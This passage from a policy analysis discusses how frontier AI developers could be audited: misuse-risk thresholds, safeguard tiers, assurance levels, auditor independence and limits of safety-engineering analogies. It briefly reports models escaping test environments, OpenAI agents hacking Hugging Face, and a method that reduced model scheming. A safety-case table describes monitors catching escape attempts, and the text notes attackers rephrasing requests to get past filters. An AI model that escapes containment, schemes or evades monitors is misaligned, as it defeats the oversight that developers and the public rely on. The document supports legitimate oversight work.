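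| Added share able to make a virus | 10 percentage points | Low | Laboratory trials could improve it |
| Share who overcome practical obstacles | One third | Medium | No direct data |
| Share of attacks that become epidemics | One fifth | Low | Limits on the extremes only |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | High | Records of natural pandemics |

A developer's tests mainly help estimate the term in the third row. Even that term is hard to quantify, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work depends on skills that nobody has written down. If AI multiplied the 1% baseline by 2.62, the upper limit for the core tasks in the 2025 novice trial, the calculation would give about 1,600 added deaths a year instead of 10,000.

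Righetti's full model includes all three groups, assumes AI would also encourage more attempts, and simulates a range of values for each term. Without AI, the model gives a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker and 2,000 expected deaths a year. With AI, these rise to about 1% and 14,000. The 90% interval for the 14,000 figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 8,000. If a standard set the limit at 5,000 expected deaths a year, both the 14,000 and 8,000 estimates would exceed it, but an auditor could not rule out that the true figure was below the limit.

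The limit would have to apply to the increase in risk rather than the total. HSE's guidance for chemical sites extends the 50-death limit to larger accidents by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the death toll. For 10,000 deaths, the fewest that Righetti counts as an epidemic, this gives one in a million a year. His estimate without AI is already 1,500 times higher, so even a harmless model would fail a limit on the total. Koessler and colleagues also generally prefer to limit the increase where AI adds to an existing risk. They want it measured in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

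The calculation can also run in reverse, from tolerated deaths to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. In the simplified version, each percentage-point increase in laboratory success adds about 1,000 deaths a year. A committee that tolerated 5,000 added deaths a year would set the threshold at five points, and a trial with about 210 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 6%. If the committee tolerated only 100, the threshold would be a tenth of a point. The same chance of detecting that increase would require about 160,000 people in each group, so the strictest limits are the least feasible to test, as with safety-critical software.

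A committee would also have to divide the tolerated risk. If ten similar models were on the market, each could account for only a tenth of it. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI developers don't know how many rivals will release similar models next year, so a regulator would have to set each model's share.

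### Safeguards for each tier

The Code requires a developer to describe the safeguards needed at each tier it has defined, but only at a "high level". Its examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.

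In IEC 61508, by contrast, the committee wrote the tables of techniques, so every developer of SIL 3 software starts from the same list. An AI standard could use the same format and marks, as in this invented example, where HR means "highly recommended" and R means "recommended".

| Safeguard | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | R | HR | HR |
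| Filtering inputs and outputs | – | HR | HR |
| Dangerous abilities available only to vetted users | – | R | HR |
| Outside experts try to defeat the safeguards before release | R | HR | HR |

The Code comes closest to such a table in its rules on protecting models from theft. Its appendix lists security measures, and a developer who departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. This resembles the rule for techniques marked HR in IEC 61508. The Code gives only examples of safeguards against misuse.

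The requirement for the pressure tank's software fell when a relief valve provided part of the protection. An AI tier, by contrast, depends on the model's ability, so it stays the same however good the other protections are. This makes the tier simpler to audit, but the developer can't use it to work out how much protection is enough.

Test results can also overstate how much a safeguard reduces risk. A filter that blocks 90% of dangerous requests could prevent far fewer than 90% of the 10,000 added deaths, because attackers can rephrase a request and try again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. A standard would therefore have to specify how long and how hard testers try to defeat each safeguard, as it would for elicitation.

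### Determinations in 2026

OpenAI's decisions on cyber capability in 2026 show how a company applies its own thresholds. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. The company described this as a precaution in the model's system card. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

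OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reaching the highest level therefore limited who could use some abilities but did not prevent a release. An auditor could check the dates and the restrictions, then ask whether OpenAI had specified these safeguards before it knew the result.

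The case also shows why the Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a developer whose model had reached it would need to define another level for cybersecurity to meet Measure 4.1. The High and Critical determinations were less than seven months apart, while the Code allows 12 months between routine reviews of a framework.

Anthropic reported a different kind of borderline result in June. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, since a model could help a capable team with known weapons without enabling it to invent new ones. An auditor would still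 need to know what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI strengthened its controls when it couldn't rule out that its model had reached a higher risk tier, whereas Anthropic judged that its model was below one. Either approach could be reasonable, but two companies with equally uncertain results could end up with different duties. A standard could require the higher tier's safeguards unless the developer can show, at a stated level of confidence, that its model hasn't reached that tier.

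### A policy that its author can change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

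Suppose a company with a close competitor continued to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards in both January and March 2026. An auditor would find a breach in January under the old pledge but not in March under the new condition, even though the model would be equally dangerous in both months. An audit against a developer's own policy can therefore show that the company kept its word, but not that the risk stayed the same.

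A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while the others continue, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model a few months later. A company might also abandon an unconditional pledge when it becomes hard to keep, so a conditional pledge that it will honour could be more useful. But in 2024, when discussing whether to count competitors' future models in the baseline, Koessler and colleagues warned that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A condition based on competitors' progress carries the same danger, and an auditor would also need a way to measure a "significant lead".

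The Code's rule against proceeding has no exception for competition. A developer might still try to create one by considering its rivals' likely behaviour when deciding which risks are acceptable. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, which receives the full framework and every update within five business days of the developer confirming them.

A standard could let developers revise their policies but stop them from loosening criteria just to avoid an inconvenient result. Stricter criteria could apply at once, while looser ones could require an outside review and apply only to models whose training starts afterwards. For the next year, the developer could report whether each model would have passed the old criteria. An auditor could check these steps from dated documents.

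### Who should set the level

Critics object that when AI developers set their own acceptable risk levels, the people who would bear the risk have no say. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, because the choice involves questions such as how much to spend to save a life and how cautious to be under uncertainty. British nuclear regulation went through a similar debate. Sir Frank Layfield recommended in an official report that HSE publish a document on tolerable risk. HSE published its first in 1988 because it believed the public should have an accurate account of major industrial risks and how companies control them.

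The arguments for leaving developers some freedom are that they know their models best and that a regulator who fixed the safeguards too early could lock in poor ones. The Code's introduction calls for recognising new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators would need considerable expertise to check a company's risk estimates and might have to produce their own.

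These arguments are stronger for letting developers choose their safeguards than for letting them choose how many deaths are acceptable. Different institutions could handle different terms in the misuse calculation. Intelligence agencies are best placed to estimate the number of attempts, and epidemiologists the number of deaths. The developer can measure how much its model adds to the chance of success, and outside testers can check the result. A public authority could then set the tolerable increase, and a standards committee could translate it into capability tiers that an auditor can apply.

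## Who audits AI developers, and against what

None of the laws or codes discussed so far sets a tolerable number of added deaths, so auditors have to judge an AI developer against something else, usually its own safety framework.

A framework might require a company to test each new model on a simulated bank network, and to filter hacking requests if the model takes over the network in at least half of its attempts. An auditor could check adherence, meaning whether the company ran the test and switched on the filter when required. The auditor could also check adequacy, meaning whether this test, threshold and filter would keep the danger low if the company followed its rules. A third option is to assess whether the model is safe enough, regardless of what the framework requires.

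An audit can assess whether a company follows its safety framework (adherence), whether the framework is good enough (adequacy), or whether the model is safe, and the results can differ. A company that follows a weak framework exactly passes on adherence but fails on adequacy. A company that skips a required hacking test on a model that can't hack fails on adherence, even though the model is safe. Another company might follow a framework that experts all consider adequate and still release a dangerous model, because the model has a capability nobody thought to test for.

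Auditors can usually determine adherence from dated records, and two auditors with the same records should agree. They need an outside criterion, such as a standard or an accepted practice, to judge adequacy. They need test results and an acceptance level to judge the model itself.

### What the laws and the Accord cover

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must review its own framework at least once every 12 months, checking both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. Because so few evaluators are available, companies may often be able to rely on a failed search.

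The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore examine a company's adherence, the adequacy of its measures and the model itself without being invited, but it has no agreed figure for acceptable risk and would have to argue each case.

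Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under SB 315, which resembles California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies verify the claims. Audits under such a law will probably focus on whether the developer follows its own framework, because the framework supplies most of the detail. A vague framework would leave the auditor little to check. The paper lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

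Annual audits can also come too late. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in less than seven months in 2026, so an auditor who visited every January would not have seen either determination until 2027.

California has started by regulating the auditors, through SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Developers don't have to undergo audits, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests they do. A company may still want an audit, because under one of the laws an audit can reduce the company's legal liability for harm.

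From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so these audits would again mostly check whether developers do so.

Auditors can also apply for a voluntary state credential as an independent verification organisation. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these organisations as having the expertise to "objectively review AI models and systems for safety risks" and recommend remedies, so their reviews could extend to whether a model is safe.

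The California laws define who may audit more clearly than what the auditor should look for. According to Mondaq, auditors who register must submit an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST. No published standard from either body sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, so two registered auditors could examine the same company against different documents.

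On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers: a company monitors its models with internal controls, an internal team checks those controls, an independent outsider checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees the reports.

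The outside auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do, so a filter designed to stop only the crudest requests could pass. The Accord sets no auditor qualifications or test methods, and companies can keep the reports secret. According to the National Law Review, companies face no penalty for ignoring the Accord.

| Regime | Adherence | Adequacy | Safety of the model |
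|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | The company's own yearly review, which the Commission can challenge | The same review, which the Commission can challenge | Outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the Commission's own evaluations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the main subject of the annual audits | Probably limited by the lack of an outside yardstick | Probably not directly |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors, if a company hires them | No common criteria yet | Credentialed organisations, if a company hires them |
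| White House Accord | An outside check that controls work as intended | The company and its board decide | No acceptance level |

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they know the practical problems but could benefit from a larger market for audits.

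| Level | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with logs, samples of training data, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
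| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and to decisions as staff make them | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

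An AAL describes the audit, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards are very poor. Safety integrity levels (SILs) have a similar name and also come in four grades, but they describe a safety function.

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call the work an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure of both. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, which is less time than even AAL-1 typically takes.

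AAL-2 auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, so their chance of finding a false result depends on the sample's size and who chooses it. Suppose a company ran 200 tests and misreported ten of them. An auditor who reruns 20 tests chosen at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one false result. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to rerun about 51 tests, a quarter of the total. If the company chooses which 20 tests the auditor may rerun, the chance could be zero. A standard could therefore set the sample size and require auditors to choose the tests at random.

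A higher assurance level gives more confidence in a finding but doesn't make the finding more important. The paper's sample conclusions for AAL-2 include a finding about adherence, in which the auditors had repeated the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An audit at AAL-3 could establish almost beyond doubt that a company follows a framework that protects nobody. A useful audit report would state the assurance level and whether the finding concerns adherence, adequacy or the model.

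### What an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which an honest, careful auditor's correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole. The auditor might test the well-guarded public model while researchers inside the company use a more capable version with wider permissions. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. Two components might each be safe alone but dangerous together, as when a developer connects a chatbot to tools that let it act for hours. Or the public interface might be secure while thieves could still copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without safeguards.

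The paper recommends auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Records of hardware use could reveal an undisclosed large training run. Interviews might show that staff routinely skip a step that the written procedure requires.

Inquiries after an incident depend even more on internal records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). In August, METR published what it called a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An investigator can't reconstruct these by questioning the finished model, and normally has to get the logs from the company under investigation. A standard could require such reports to state on the first page who selected the logs, whether the investigators could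 demand more, and whether the company could change the text.

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since auditors could leak trade secrets or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies from other fields, such as working on the company's premises or showing certain files only to part of the audit team. Auditors may also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its model on them. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in which neither side has to reveal its secrets. So far they have used it only on small models that were not in commercial service.

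A company might still refuse to give an auditor access. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get enough evidence may have to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. A clause making unjustified refusal a non-conformity could be one of the clearest in a standard.

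Audit findings also need to expire. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor the public system automatically. They would state in each report the conditions it depends on, and the report would lapse when those conditions change. For the company with the simulated bank, the finding might apply only to a named version of the model with the filter at a stated setting. If the company changed that setting, the auditor could tell customers within hours that the finding no longer applied.

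### Who pays the auditor

AI companies generally choose their evaluators and control their access, and often pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assemblymember behind AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

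Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists sees a parallel in bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline model. A company that can consult all five and publish only the best result has an 83% chance of getting an approval, compared with 30% if someone else assigns it a single auditor.

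AB 1405 addresses some conflicts of interest. According to Mondaq, it bars auditors from taking on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and from assessing their own earlier work. They can't assign anyone who was responsible at the audited company for the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, and they must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A regulator could check the last three rules from contracts, staff records and files, but would have to judge which interests impair objectivity.

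Under these rules, auditors still depend on repeat business from the companies they audit. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that would hire the evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. California's expert group suggested in November that the state consider assigning the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, but only at AAL-3 and above.

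A common fund would not remove all of the pressure that Saurous described, because some of it comes from the need for future access. An evaluator paid by the state could still worry that a company would give it minimal access next time. A legal right to access would help more. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to admit several groups, to give each the same access as their own safety staff, and to leave them full editorial control.

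### How many auditors the work would need

At current prices, cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter expected its duties to cover 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each bought a $1 million audit every year, the total would be $15 million, a small sum for an industry where individual companies earn tens of billions.

Staff would be harder to find. Suppose each annual audit takes ten specialists four months (the staffing figures here are invented). Fifteen audits would need 600 months of work, or 50 people working full time. If each company also released four models a year, and each release needed ten people for a month, the total would double to 100 people. AI companies also want to hire people with these skills, and California's 12-month rule stops some people who leave a company from immediately auditing it.

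One organisation is unlikely to have every skill an audit needs. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, say an assessment may require experts in fields including cybersecurity, privacy, bias, mental health and physical safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire subcontractors for biology or security. The lead auditor would still need to know enough to notice when a subcontractor had missed something.

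### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases usually cover finished products, but OpenAI's September 2026 proposal concerns safety cases for training runs, when the model is still changing and customers cannot use it. Harm at this stage is a practical concern. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

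In a hypothetical example, the top claim might be that nothing the model does during the run will cause serious harm outside the company, and four smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Possible evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no usable route to the internet | Outside specialists try to find one and fail | Someone changes the network or adds a tool |
| Monitors notice any attempt to get out | Monitors catch all 300 attempts that staff stage | The model becomes better at hiding its actions |
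| Staff can stop the run within five minutes | Timed drills, including some at night | The run moves to other computers |
| The model can't yet find unknown software flaws by itself | Tests on a saved version | Training continues beyond that version |

As with the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians, 300 attempts staged by staff without a miss support a limit of one miss in 100, provided that the model's own attempts resemble the staged ones. Training may also make the model more capable every day, so the evidence for the last claim starts to go out of date immediately. The safety case would have to specify how often staff test a new saved version of the model and which result stops the training run.

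An AAL-1 auditor sees one system for a few weeks and accepts the company's account of its training, so they could not check a safety case for continuing a training run. AAL-2 auditors verify most or all parts of a company's safety cases, but many would arrive after the run had finished. They could still establish whether the company had stopped when its own rules required it to. An auditor would need to follow decisions as they happened to assess, before the next stage of training began, whether it was safe. Brundage and colleagues reserve this for AAL-3.

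California Governor Gavin Newsom's September order asked experts whether the law should require developers of the most advanced models to have auditors inside the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. These auditors could watch a training run from day to day. They could also become too friendly with the people they audit, so rotating them regularly would be a sensible precaution.

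### Proposals for common criteria

The same order led to an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented in Washington on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. On audits, the report mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. Independent organisations would then test and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California.

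UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from the Anadolu news agency, says licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise, and that the state's standards would refer to national and international ones. The proposal will not be binding unless the legislature acts.

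State standards would give auditors an external measure of adequacy, which SB 53 doesn't provide. But if each organisation writes its own test procedures, two of them could apply the same standard to the same model and reach different conclusions. The state could measure this disagreement by having every licensed organisation test the same model and comparing the results before relying on any of them. Testing laboratories in other fields routinely run such comparisons.

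An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a separate standards commission, which a California State Assembly analysis says would have published two sets of criteria. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and advanced standards would have recognised systems that went substantially further and followed emerging best practice. The signed laws give the Government Operations Agency a narrower task. Asianet Newsable reports that the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027.

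Brundage and colleagues want a national body to oversee AI auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This would let specialists update the details without leaving AI companies in charge of them.

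The companies that signed the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices themselves. They know more than anyone else about how their models work, but they have an interest in choosing criteria they already meet, and the Accord doesn't give outsiders a vote on the standards.

### Fixed criteria and box-ticking

Common criteria can make audits worse if companies treat them as a checklist. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will examine whatever is easiest to read and overlook what is most dangerous.

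The criteria may also become outdated. A demanding list of hacking tasks might become trivial within a year, and a company could pass it with a model that had become far more dangerous. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests could outlast a rule on exactly how to build a model.

An auditor without criteria can only offer an opinion. If the auditor considers a company's filter too weak and the company disagrees, neither can cite a text that settles the dispute. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements prevent companies from staging tests merely to reassure the public. But vague duties don't prevent minimal compliance and may make it easier, because a company required to have "effective" controls can choose an undemanding definition of "effective".

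The objection is strongest against fixed lists of dangerous abilities and safeguards, which companies can target and which go out of date. It is much weaker against rules on how to conduct the audit. Such rules can require the auditor to choose the sample at random, test the version on sale, record refusals of access and send the full findings to a regulator, and they don't become obsolete when a better model arrives. A company that followed them only to satisfy the law would still undergo a real check.

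Auditors need more freedom in the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process in which auditors can choose their methods, define their own measures and widen the inquiry when they notice a problem. A standard could set a minimum set of tests and reserve, say, a quarter of the auditor's hours for questions the company doesn't know in advance. The regulator could check time sheets to confirm that auditors used those hours, and could have a second team repeat a few audits each year to see whether the first team missed anything important.

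## Where the comparison with safety-critical engineering fails

Most proposals for auditing AI developers borrow from industries in which a failure can kill people, and some of what they borrow fits well. A trained model's failures, like those of other software, are systematic. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that statistics on random breakdowns can't uncover the design problems behind such failures. An auditor therefore has good reason to examine how the developer works, as an assessor of the pressure tank's software does.

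*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes management methods that should also suit AI. A developer can keep a hazard log, which records each known hazard and who has to deal with it. The developer can also name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the risk that remains after the safeguards. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. The risk owner would accept the remaining scheming or order more work.

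Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from a model's whole life, starting before training. They criticise existing AI safety cases for arguing mainly that a finished model passed its tests. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers make throughout development, and a birdstrike test is one step among many. Rules on change control, independent review and incident reporting carry over to AI just as easily. An auditor who knows little about neural networks can check whether an outsider reviewed a change, or whether staff reported a failed safeguard within a week.

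The technical methods carry over less well. Khlaaf notes that developers can build confidence in ordinary software through formal verification and comprehensive testing, but have no equivalents for trained models, whose design determines how they learn and not what they learn. A committee could therefore copy many of the management clauses in older standards but would need new technique tables. Six other differences between general-purpose models and safety-critical systems make it unclear whether the standard could work at all.

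### No fixed function

General-purpose models have no operational design domain like the shuttle's, and Khlaaf argues that the number of possible applications makes evaluating their risk and safety "intractable". She contrasts this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle for every use.

Her remedy is to define an operational design domain for each application of the model, using five baseline categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors consider what could go wrong when these categories combine. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier was trained on data that represented some groups poorly, so it may miss a cancer on darker skin. The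 assessors rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, add safeguards, and repeat the ratings until no undesirable risk remains.

Counting only the main entries in Khlaaf's lists, a single field has roughly 6,400 combinations of conditions, and all 17 fields have more than 100,000. Like the shuttle's manufacturer, a hospital could manage its own field by testing pairs of conditions, which would take about 150 well-chosen combinations. But a model's developer can't do this for every customer, many of whom will think of uses the developer never considered.

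The best reply is that a standard for catastrophic risks starts from a few named harms, so it doesn't have to cover every use. Its operational design domain can be the conditions under which people access the model. A developer might claim that its safeguards are sufficient when the model serves identified business customers, has no connection to laboratory equipment, and never runs unsupervised for more than an hour. An auditor could check all three conditions. Feakins and colleagues also find common ground between the fields, since what AI researchers call a threat model appears to match what safety engineers call a hazardous event.

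Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) state in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that there is no standard method for assuring "general" safety. They also criticize developers for promising to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a quantitative threshold. A standards committee could define catastrophe using attacker profiles and rules for counting casualties, but it has no good way to assure general safety, because a general-purpose model has no fixed function. No standard can therefore certify such a model as safe. A feasible standard would cover only named harms under stated conditions, so a model that passed could still recommend the wrong dose of a medicine.

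### Harm from a model that does what it was asked

Safety engineering also deals with hazards from equipment that works exactly as specified, so a model that correctly explains how to make a pathogen isn't outside its scope just because the model hasn't malfunctioned. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car that reaches the correct lane by forcing a cyclist to brake harder than that has performed its function but violated the safety requirement. ISO 21448 likewise covers functions that cause harm without malfunctioning.

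Khlaaf objects when AI developers equate safety with alignment, the effort to make a system follow human goals and values. A system can do what its user intends and still harm other people. This matters for catastrophic risks because a model that followed instructions perfectly would help someone planning an attack.

A model's safeguards can be compared to the guard on an industrial press. The press is dangerous because of what it is built to do, and the guard is a separate part that keeps hands out. Similarly, a filter that lets through a request it should have stopped has failed in the ordinary sense. Testers can measure how often this happens, and engineers can look for the cause.

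A machine guard can block every hand, whatever the reason it is there, but the same question about a pathogen could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of those requests but also blocks 1% of legitimate ones. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests for every attacker's request it stopped. Customers would constantly press the developer to loosen it.

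Filters can also miss a danger that no single request reveals, because some combinations of safe queries can be unsafe (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Developers can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but this sacrifices some beneficial uses. A standard would therefore need limits on missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, as well as tests that spread a dangerous task over several conversations. These clauses are harder to write than a rule about the width of an opening, but an auditor could still apply them.

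### Attackers who adapt

An attacker may well choose the part of a system that nobody is watching, whereas corrosion doesn't spread to a particular contact because engineers have stopped inspecting it. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, explains that past statistics are a poor guide to security risk in railway signalling because targeted attacks aren't random and the risk can change immediately when someone discovers a new vulnerability. He considers it a fallacy to quantify risk reduction for security the way engineers do for safety.

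Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, and security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Misuse of an AI model involves both, because someone defeats the model's safeguards to harm other people. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that misuse is an old problem in nuclear technology and ordinary software, and argue that it isn't the kind of context-specific hazard that safety engineering deals with. If they are right, standards drafters also need methods from security.

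Confusing safety with security can leave gaps in an audit. *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026) discusses the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both. In one example, a safety argument for a self-driving car covers every hazard the engineers identified, but an attacker could still defeat it by tampering with a software update that changes how the car perceives obstacles. Reviewers who see both problems as *anquan* may check the hazard list thoroughly and never ask how the manufacturer protects its updates.

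IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, already defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system must withstand. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives the wording for levels 2 to 4, and *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) links level 4 to states that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The right-hand column is an invented equivalent for AI models.

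| Security level | Attacker in IEC 62443 | Possible equivalent for misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or unintended violation | A user who comes across dangerous advice by accident |
| SL 2 | Simple means, few resources, generic skills, low motivation | Someone who copies a published way around the safeguards |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific skills, moderate motivation | A skilled group that spends weeks looking for a new way |
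| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, specific skills, high motivation | A state agency with its own specialists and months to spend |

The operator divides the plant into zones and, for each zone, chooses a level from 0 to 4 for each of seven groups of requirements, such as access control and confidentiality. A zone therefore has 5⁷, or 78,125, possible profiles. Part 3-3 lists the requirements for the chosen levels, with 41 at level 1. Braband found that railway safety standards directly covered more than half of those 41. An auditor can work from this list without anyone estimating how many attackers exist.

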